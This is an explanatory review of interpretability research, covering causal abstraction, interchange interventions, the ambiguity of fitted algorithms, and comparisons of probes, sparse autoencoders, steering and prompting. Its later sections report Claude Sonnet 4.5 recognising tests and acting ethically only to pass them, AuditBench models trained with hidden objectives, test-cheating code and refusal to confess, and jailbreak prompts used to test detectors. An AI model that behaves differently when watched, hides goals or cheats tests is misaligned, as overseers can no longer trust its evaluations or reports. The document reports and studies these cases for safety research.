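On one influential account, a high-level description is true of a network if changing a variable in the description always has the same result as making the matching change inside the network. This test is much stricter than comparing outputs, but its result depends on how researchers map the description's variables to the network's internal states. If they allow any mapping, nearly every algorithm for a task fits nearly every network that can do the task. Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs rule out some false matches, but several algorithms can still fit the same network, and a description that fits may not be useful.

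### Testing a description by swapping

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use an account called causal abstraction to define what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out a particular computation. They treat both the network and the description as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

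One map, τ, turns each state of the network L into values for the variables of the description H. Another map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the description. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. "Run" means the state that results from running the model. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the description.

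Suppose a network outputs a + b + c, and we think it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Its outputs alone can't test this, because every correct method gives the same outputs. We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). We then replace the part of the base run's activations that we think holds S with the same part from the source run. If our description is right, S becomes 9 and c stays 3, so the network should output 12. This test is called an interchange intervention, and it is activation patching with a hypothesis that predicts the exact output.

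One swap is not enough, because in this example any two of the three numbers would also give 12. We need a second source to tell the pairs apart.

| What the copied part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the description's. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 93%. The number needs a baseline, since guessing is right half the time on a task with two equally common answers.

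### Finding a variable in a distributed code

If S had its own unit, we could copy that unit, but in a distributed representation we first have to find the right direction. Suppose the network has two units, A = 0.6S + 0.8c and B = 0.8S − 0.6c, and outputs 1.4A + 0.2B. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives A = 4.2 and B = 0.6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives A = 10.2 and B = 3.6. Copying only A from the source changes the output to 14.4, and copying only B changes it to 6.6. S lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with c at right angles to it. If we copy only the component along that direction, A becomes 7.8, B becomes 5.4, and the output is 12.

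Geiger and colleagues call this change of coordinates a translation. It is invertible, so it loses no information about the network's state. On their account, a network carries out a computation if the high-level description of that computation is an abstraction of some translation of the network, and the translation belongs to a suitable class.

Researchers can find a translation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation until the swaps give the predicted outputs. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier tried this on a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or both differed. They could not find sets of neurons that stood for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but they found both variables after a rotation.

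### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

A rotation only turns the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function within each layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that does the task, in the sense that every swap gives the predicted output. The proof makes five assumptions:

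- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
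- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second one almost surely. The two-unit network above does not satisfy it, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give S = 3 and c = 3. No map could recover b + c from its activations, so the hypothesis that the network first adds b and c does fail.

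The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single number can identify any item in a countable list. The map can therefore turn each pattern of activations into a list of numbers that each identify the whole pattern. The number assigned to S, like each of the others, then contains everything about the input, including S. Without an intervention, applying the map and then its inverse restores the original activations, so the network behaves normally.

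After a swap, the number for S identifies (4, 5, 6) and the remaining numbers identify (1, 2, 3). No normal run produces this mixture, so the inverse map can be defined to send it to an otherwise unused pattern of activations that makes the network output 12. There are always enough unused patterns, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many patterns that lead to a given output.

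The addition therefore happens in the map. The network supplies only a pattern that leads to the output 12, and the same construction would work for any other algorithm.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from a selection of neurons to a rotation to an invertible neural network.

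The first experiment used a small network that compared pairs of objects with over 99% accuracy. When the map was a rotation, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two separate comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are harder to find there. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% IIA in an untrained network with random weights.

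The language-model experiments used the names task from the study of GPT-2 small. The algorithm's single intermediate variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared and reappeared. Only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the flexible map reached 100% even when the weights were random.

The largest of these models began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map had an almost perfect IIA at every stage. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The proof doesn't cover models that can't do the task, so the problem arises in more cases than the theorem covers.

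Even flexible maps failed to fit one algorithm for the pairs task, which copied the first object and did the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. With 1,000 training examples, the flexible map fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. Which algorithms fit a network therefore depends partly on the size of the map researchers train.

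### Several algorithms for one network

Allowing only rotations prevents the map from working as a lookup table, but more than one high-level description may still fit the network. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three units and then adds all three in one step. With the base and source inputs above, swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the units from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3) and the output to 12, as we would expect if the network first computed a + b. But swapping along (0, 1, 1) gives (1, 5, 6), as if it first computed b + c, and (1, 0, 1) works equally well for a + c. All three hypotheses pass every swap, although the network never computes a partial sum.

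In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. They kept the networks small enough to check every possible explanation, and found widespread ambiguity. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of its activation space.

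Two circuits for the same task can both be real. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that can take over the names task, so an explanation that mentions only one circuit is incomplete. Explanations are harder to reconcile when they propose algorithms with different intermediate results. Nobody can list every explanation of a large model, so a researcher who finds one that fits doesn't know how many others would. The networks in the study were tiny, however, and larger ones could be much more or less ambiguous.

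### Which maps should count?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that, on a naive account of computation, a physical object can trivially carry out a computation, because one can always pair its successive states with the steps of a program. Many people thought stricter causal requirements would solve this. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that such requirements are not enough if researchers can define the parts of the system however they like.

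An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read a direction, so the network could use a variable found this way. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly. They do mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that encode a symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's length.

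Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for nonlinear encoding in language models too. One of their examples is that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues would call this a linear feature with more than one dimension, since a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. But a linear map could still miss a variable that the network uses, and a flexible map could appear to find one that the network doesn't have.

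Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the names task, Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that could contain names from the training data. When they tested with entirely different names, even the flexible map failed on the random version of the 410-million-parameter model, probably because it had memorised facts about particular names. On the trained version, the flexible map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. This is good evidence that testing on new inputs can expose a false match, but the researcher has to know in which respect the inputs need to be new.

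Geiger and colleagues hold that the choice of maps should depend on what we want the explanation for, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. They describe a circuit for the pairs task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but that can be worked out from the two results it does compute, so an invertible map can turn it into the standard circuit, which compares each pair and then compares the results. However, setting the first comparison by hand would also require rewriting the rule that produces the final answer. They ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit carries out the standard algorithm.

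The purpose also matters when a description fits imperfectly. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as matching. A description that includes this exception fits better than the simple rule without it. But only the simple rule lets us say that the network made a mistake, and on many philosophical accounts, something can represent the world only if it can also misrepresent it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that to speak of representation at all, we may have to prefer some descriptions to more accurate ones.

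Once researchers have specified which maps and inputs they allow, whether the swaps succeed is a matter of fact, so explanations are not arbitrary.

### Testing the tests

After choosing a map, one still needs to measure how well the description fits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares such measures on ten simulated systems, some static and some changing over time, for which the right high-level explanation is not in dispute. The researchers wrote each system's map by hand. They then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched, and checked whether each measure distinguished the valid explanation from the broken one.

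They tried over 30 measures. Some compare only outputs, some compare how outputs respond to inputs, and some compare the information in the internal states, as probes do. Others intervene on the system. Only these were reliable, and only if they also tested the parts that the explanation leaves out.

This result suggests that it is important to check the intermediate variables and the parts left out of the explanation, but IIA usually does neither. It measures only the final output, so an intermediate variable could be wrong without lowering the score. It also assumes that the omitted parts don't matter. Suppose our adding network has an extra unit that feeds into the output but is zero on every test input. Every swap gives the right answer, yet setting that unit to 5 changes an output of 12 to 17, so the explanation should have included it.

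Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error. For each intervention on the description, it samples many matching interventions on the system. For example, S = 9 could come from 4 + 5 or from 1 + 8, and if c is 3, the output should be 12 in both cases. This is a causal version of screening off. The measure also disturbs parts of the system that aren't in the explanation, and it combines all the mismatches into one score. It passed every test, sometimes with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

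They used the same ten systems to design the measure, so it still needs testing on others. The maps were also handmade, so the benchmark shows which measures to trust for a given map but not how to choose the map. A strict measure can also count against an explanation that is correct for every input the network will meet, if it sets a unit to a value that the unit never takes in practice.

### When do two networks use the same method?

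If several algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way than to name the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

By this definition, "add a and b first" and "add b and c first" are different interpretations. Both fit the three-unit network, but only the first fits the two-unit network. Two interpretations can therefore be indistinguishable in one network and still have different implications for others.

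Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score they call congruity. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks use the same method, its own variant should be more similar only about half of the time. The score is

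1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison in either direction, and s is how often the variant was more similar. If the variant is more similar in 100 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 1. If it is more similar in 190, congruity is 0.1.

They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that use counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely two methods are related.

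In language models doing the names task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and medium and a different one shared by the Pythia models. But the two families also differ in their training data and architecture, which could lower the similarity of their activations even if they used the same method. The test with known algorithms is better evidence, because networks with the same algorithm had different architectures and weights. Any errors in the circuits also affect the score, since a variant that changes a component the network needs may no longer use the same method.

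Hu and colleagues likewise recommend looking for what stays the same across networks and training runs. They cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features, but the subspaces those features covered were reproducible, so a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about any one feature.

### A consistent description may not be a better one

A description can sometimes agree with a network too easily. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that merging all of a system's states into one passes the usual consistency tests, because the resulting description contains no information about the system and so never contradicts it.

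The paper therefore adds the requirement that a coarse-graining improve an attribute the researcher has named, such as a measure of predictive power or symmetry. To count as emergence, the coarse-graining must also belong to a class the researcher has declared admissible and do more than rename the states.

Two comparisons show that the amount of simplification can't determine whether a high-level description is true. The paper reduces two polygons from 81 corners to 9. Both measures of symmetry improve for one polygon, but for the second, one measure improves and one gets worse. The paper also reduces two networks of 450 nodes to 9 groups each. Connectivity improves on all three measures in one network and worsens on all three in the other.

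The adding network shows how much depends on the chosen attribute. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are four descriptions that are all consistent with it:

| Description | Number of states | Predicts the output? | Predicts what happens if S changes and c does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| S and c | 190 | Yes | Yes |
| The total | 28 | Yes | No |
| A single state | 1 | No | No |

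If we only want to predict the output, the total is the best of the four. If we also want to predict the effect of changing S, we need S and c. A single state is best only if simplicity is all that matters, so the attributes we choose have to include something the description is good for. The paper allows for several attributes at once but leaves the choice to researchers in each field. A claim that a high-level description improves on the network is therefore incomplete without a statement of what has improved.

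## Do mechanistic or systems-level tools work better?

Which tools work better depends on the task. Systems-level tools have done better at detecting a property that researchers can already name. Mechanistic methods give the most detailed explanations of how a model computes a particular answer, though only for some prompts. Careful prompting has often worked better than both for predicting a model's behaviour, changing it or uncovering a hidden flaw.

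### The case against taking models apart

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the mechanistic approach in their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They also note that people often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the next, and they see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could follow.

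They also think the aim is contradictory. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte. If such an explanation existed, it would suggest that the model could be far smaller. Shortening the explanation also leaves out rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Many of a model's risks lie in those cases, so an explanation that omits them is of little use for safety.

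Finally, they call the returns on more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". Pictures of what activates a neuron in an image classifier looked meaningful, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. Google DeepMind spent months studying how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but the components it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

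Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working top-down with representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. They credit this method, which Hendrycks helped develop, with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They would still allow some mechanistic research, but with fewer resources.

### How well the arguments hold up

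A model's size is a good argument against explaining all of it in a paragraph, but most mechanistic studies explain one behaviour at a time. One sentence can describe how GPT-2 small, which has over 100 million weights, does the names task. A short program could do the same task but nothing else, so the short explanation does not imply that the model is needlessly large. Engineers could also use a thousand such explanations without memorising them, as they do with aircraft manuals. The size objection may still apply to much of what a model does, since researchers have found compact accounts of only a few behaviours.

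Meteorologists ignore individual molecules because they can't measure them all, and because molecular details don't improve a forecast once pressure and temperature are known. The first reason doesn't apply to a neural network, since researchers can read every weight, change one and run the model again on the same input. Researchers haven't yet established that the second applies. Molecules of one kind are interchangeable, while training adjusts each weight individually, which is why Krakauer and colleagues group trained networks with organisms rather than fluids. No one has found variables that do for a language model what pressure and temperature do for air, so the comparison with weather is a reason to look for such variables but doesn't show that they exist.

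The analysis takes a lot of work even with full access to the model, as the months spent on Chinchilla show. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models keep most of their behaviours when researchers delete whole layers, and infer that researchers can learn little from single components. Self-repair explains at least some of this robustness, so the effect of deleting a component is a poor measure of what it normally does.

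Systems-level summaries lose rare cases too. Suppose 99 of 100 examples of deception shift a model's activations by (1, 0), and one shifts them by (0, 1). The average shift is (0.99, 0.01), and the unusual example scores only about 0.01 along that direction, so a detector based on the average would miss it. A steering vector of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, so it is about as compressed as a few pages of explanation. A circuit can help researchers find rare cases, as it did with the sentences that make GPT-2 small fail on the names task.

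The record is also more mixed than the article suggests. Saliency maps don't identify a model's working parts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts them in a different category from mechanistic methods. The simple baseline that beat sparse autoencoders was a linear probe, which reads a direction in the model's activations. That result supports the article's preference for directions, but it isn't evidence against looking inside models. The article's complaint is strongest if "returns" means practical benefits for safety, and much weaker if it includes understanding. For example, Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition has passed severe tests.

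### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, some of the leading mechanistic researchers conceded part of the argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The obstacles it names include superposition, self-repair and the error that remains when dictionaries reconstruct activations. Newer models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

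The team credits interpretability with discovering that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and it rejects the claim that the work returned almost nothing. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed. It now judges research by whether a method helps with a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a future one, and it recommends trying the simplest methods first.

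Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not do better than this simple vector, and the researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. Google DeepMind warns that such an intervention can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

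Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably welcome the example, but the DeepMind team reaches its position without arguing that complex systems must be studied from the top down. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, and it would judge that work by the same standard as everything else.

One critique of that standard, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes the original programme as a slow bet that understanding will prove useful in ways no one can specify in advance. Proxy tasks cannot measure that kind of benefit. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and doubts that long projects make progress without intermediate results, so the two sides disagree partly about how much time there is.

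Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more hopeful in April 2025, when he called for more mechanistic work and expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. In an article the following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott used his comparison against him, pointing out that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. Anthropic's researchers have used both kinds of tool. They developed attribution graphs, but used a plain steering vector when they had to test a model before release.

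### Detecting a known property

The DeepMind team had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested ways to detect harmful user requests. One detector was a linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The others could use only one or a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected these sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

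They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, phrases designed to get around a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

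The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single dictionary entry could separate even the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The dictionary loses information, which is part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that scores 0.999 ranks one pair in 1,000 wrongly, while one that scores 0.95 ranks one in 20 wrongly. Smith and colleagues do not conclude that the model has a single concept of harmful intent. The probe may combine many concepts, which is fine for detection but would matter in an explanation.

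*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such comparisons mostly use clear categories, good labels and test data much like the training data, so they may underestimate how well sparse autoencoders work in real use. The last objection doesn't apply to the harmful-intent experiment, because its test data came from different prompt sources and used different jailbreaks than its training data.

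In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods on two Gemma 2 models. At each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder entries. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples that contained it. The researchers then tested how well each method could detect the concept in new texts and make the Gemma model write about it.

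| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
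| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not applicable | 0.615 |

The detection test was fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model. The sparse autoencoder scored only 0.695 because the dictionary entry was chosen by its published label. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the entry instead, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionary usually did contain a useful direction.

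These experiments compare two ways of learning directions, which is a narrower question than whether mechanistic or systems-level tools work better. An autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of directions without examples of any chosen property, while a probe learns one direction from examples of the property it has to detect. Unsurprisingly, the probe detects the property better when such examples exist. The results are evidence against using dictionaries as detectors. They also cast some doubt on circuits that researchers build from dictionary entries, but none of these experiments tested a circuit.

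### Finding a planted flaw

A probe is useless to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Auditing tests imitate this situation by hiding a flaw in a model and asking an investigator to find it. In an early test, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated these tests in *AuditBench* to compare many tools.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version opposes the regulation of AI, and another writes code that passes tests by cheating. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

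The three best tools used only the model's text inputs and outputs, not its internals. One has the model continue plain text without the usual chat format, another has it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These methods did not improve the agent's success rate when it had to apply them itself, but success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and ran them all.

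Tools that read or change activations helped the agent only with the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. For these models, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Steering the models towards honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported flaws they did not have and the agent wasted time on these.

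Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with one clear exception. For one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Several other tools led to 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent never worked out that the model was faking its test results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because useful evidence does not help an investigator who can't turn it into the right hypothesis. The tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

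### Changing behaviour

In AxBench, a language model rates each answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction, and is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so an answer that fails completely on one scores zero. Prompting scored highest, followed by several kinds of fine-tuning. Difference of means beat sparse autoencoders, but both did badly. The linear probe was almost the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering, which is further evidence that a probe can be accurate without having found a direction the model uses.

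Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels made the benchmark unfair to sparse autoencoders. They relabelled entries by checking which were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a topic, such as baseball. They then kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these entries came close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA fine-tuning, but remained below prompting.

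This shows that a good dictionary entry can control a model much better than the original results suggested. But the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept entries that matched a topic well, while AxBench sampled its concepts at random. The fine-tuning score also comes from the original concepts, which were probably harder than the new topics, since prompting scored lower on them. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful in research, for confirming what an entry means.

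Prompting does not always work best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in a given language. The score, out of 100, combines how often the answer was in the right language with how relevant it was, averaged over 32 languages. A difference-of-means vector scored 84.5, and a prompt in English scored 67.7. The difference-of-means method scored 42.3 when applied to a sparse autoencoder's entries. The autoencoder experiment added the reconstruction error back after the change, so its lower score cannot simply be due to lost information.

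LAPE, which selects individual neurons that are active mainly for one language, scored 80.1 in the same test. Small units can therefore be effective targets for steering when the network represents a property in particular neurons. Language may also be unusually easy to steer because it affects every word of an answer, while many AxBench concepts are as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Steering is most valuable when prompting would not work. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was not being tested might only have made it more suspicious, and according to Google DeepMind, sufficiently realistic test data is very hard to produce. In such cases, steering with a crude direction can be the best available option, even if other methods would perform better in a general comparison.

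### Predicting and explaining behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test interpretability tools on flaws that no one had planted. For example, when Gemma 3 27B was given a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), 26 of its 30 responses gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses made this mistake, so the original names had caused it.

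An automated system found thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as real causes, and those that changed it by at most 15 points counted as false leads. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two used trained language models, one to answer questions about activations and the other to describe them in words.

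None of the tools improved the predictions overall. This held for the two models studied and for predictors from three companies. Having another model optimise the prompts and settings overnight did not help. The tools improved some predictions but made about as many worse. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the verbal descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

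This helps explain why similar tools had done well in some auditing tests. A planted flaw often leaves an idea in the activations that didn't come from the prompt, and an investigator can look for such ideas. But the cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, as the parameter names were, so finding it in the activations adds little.

Karvonen and colleagues also examined the common claim that these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. They looked at four published cases in which verbal descriptions of activations had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a tool for discovery should be judged by whether it finds causes that a well-informed reader of the transcript would miss.

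Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude tools that intervene on the model, because running the edited prompt would have given the right answer at once. This is an important limit of the experiment, which did not test steering, activation patching or attribution graphs. They suggest that activations alone may not be enough to reveal causes, and that researchers may need weights or circuits. If so, the failure is stronger evidence against reading activations than against tracing mechanisms.

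The edits to the script show which words cause Gemma's mistake, but not how the model gets from those words to the wrong range. To explain that, researchers need to follow the computation, which the mechanistic approach does better. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues identified an intermediate step, traced its connections and replaced it to change the answer. The J-lens can reveal intermediate steps with less work, but it doesn't identify the components that produce them. Attribution graphs can give a fuller explanation, but their account is satisfying for only a minority of prompts.

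### Can the two levels correct each other?

Many researchers regard the approaches as complementary. They often cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level how it represents and transforms information, and the implementational level which physical parts carry this out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tools for studying both brains and networks by these levels. In the modular-addition network, the levels correspond to the sums it computes, the rotations it uses and the neurons that carry them out.

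In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) propose starting with a systematic catalogue of language models' behaviour, sorted into categories that explain performance on many tasks. Mechanistic researchers would then know what they have to explain. The automated search by Karvonen and colleagues makes part of this practical, since a complete investigation of one behaviour costs about one or two dollars.

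In several cases, work at one level has exposed a mistake at another, which supports the claim that every level has something to contribute.

In the harmful-intent experiment, the dictionary and the probes each revealed a problem affecting the other. In an early version, one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked their data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe could have scored well by learning this difference, so they removed such formatting quirks before training the final detectors. The probe later beat the dictionary, but Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, except by reading through the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* obtained similar results with simpler methods, so a dictionary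 may not be necessary for finding such problems. Conversely, the probe on the reconstructed activations showed that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent.

In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues used systematic behavioural tests to correct the labels of several features. The geometry of Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of line lengths showed that many seemingly separate features were pieces of one curve.

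The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a weakness in starting from a catalogue of behaviours. The model acted differently when it recognised a test, so the catalogue would have recorded no misaligned behaviour. Researchers discovered this measurement problem by changing the model's activations with a systems-level tool, without knowing the circuit. The case therefore supports examining models' internals more than it supports breaking them down into components.

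The modular-addition network is better evidence for mechanistic tools, because decoding its circuit revealed a change of method that didn't show up in its accuracy. The local learning coefficient detected a similar change in another network without any decoding, but it could not identify the new method as rotation.

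## Which philosophical accounts of emergence fit the findings?

Most of the findings fit weak accounts of emergence, which hold that a network's parts fix everything it does but that a list of the parts is not enough to understand or predict it. No finding supports strong emergence in a network's behaviour. The weak accounts use different tests, so they can give different results for the same network. For example, the modular-addition network has a short, accurate summary, which makes it emergent under one account and not emergent under another.

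### What is left for strong emergence?

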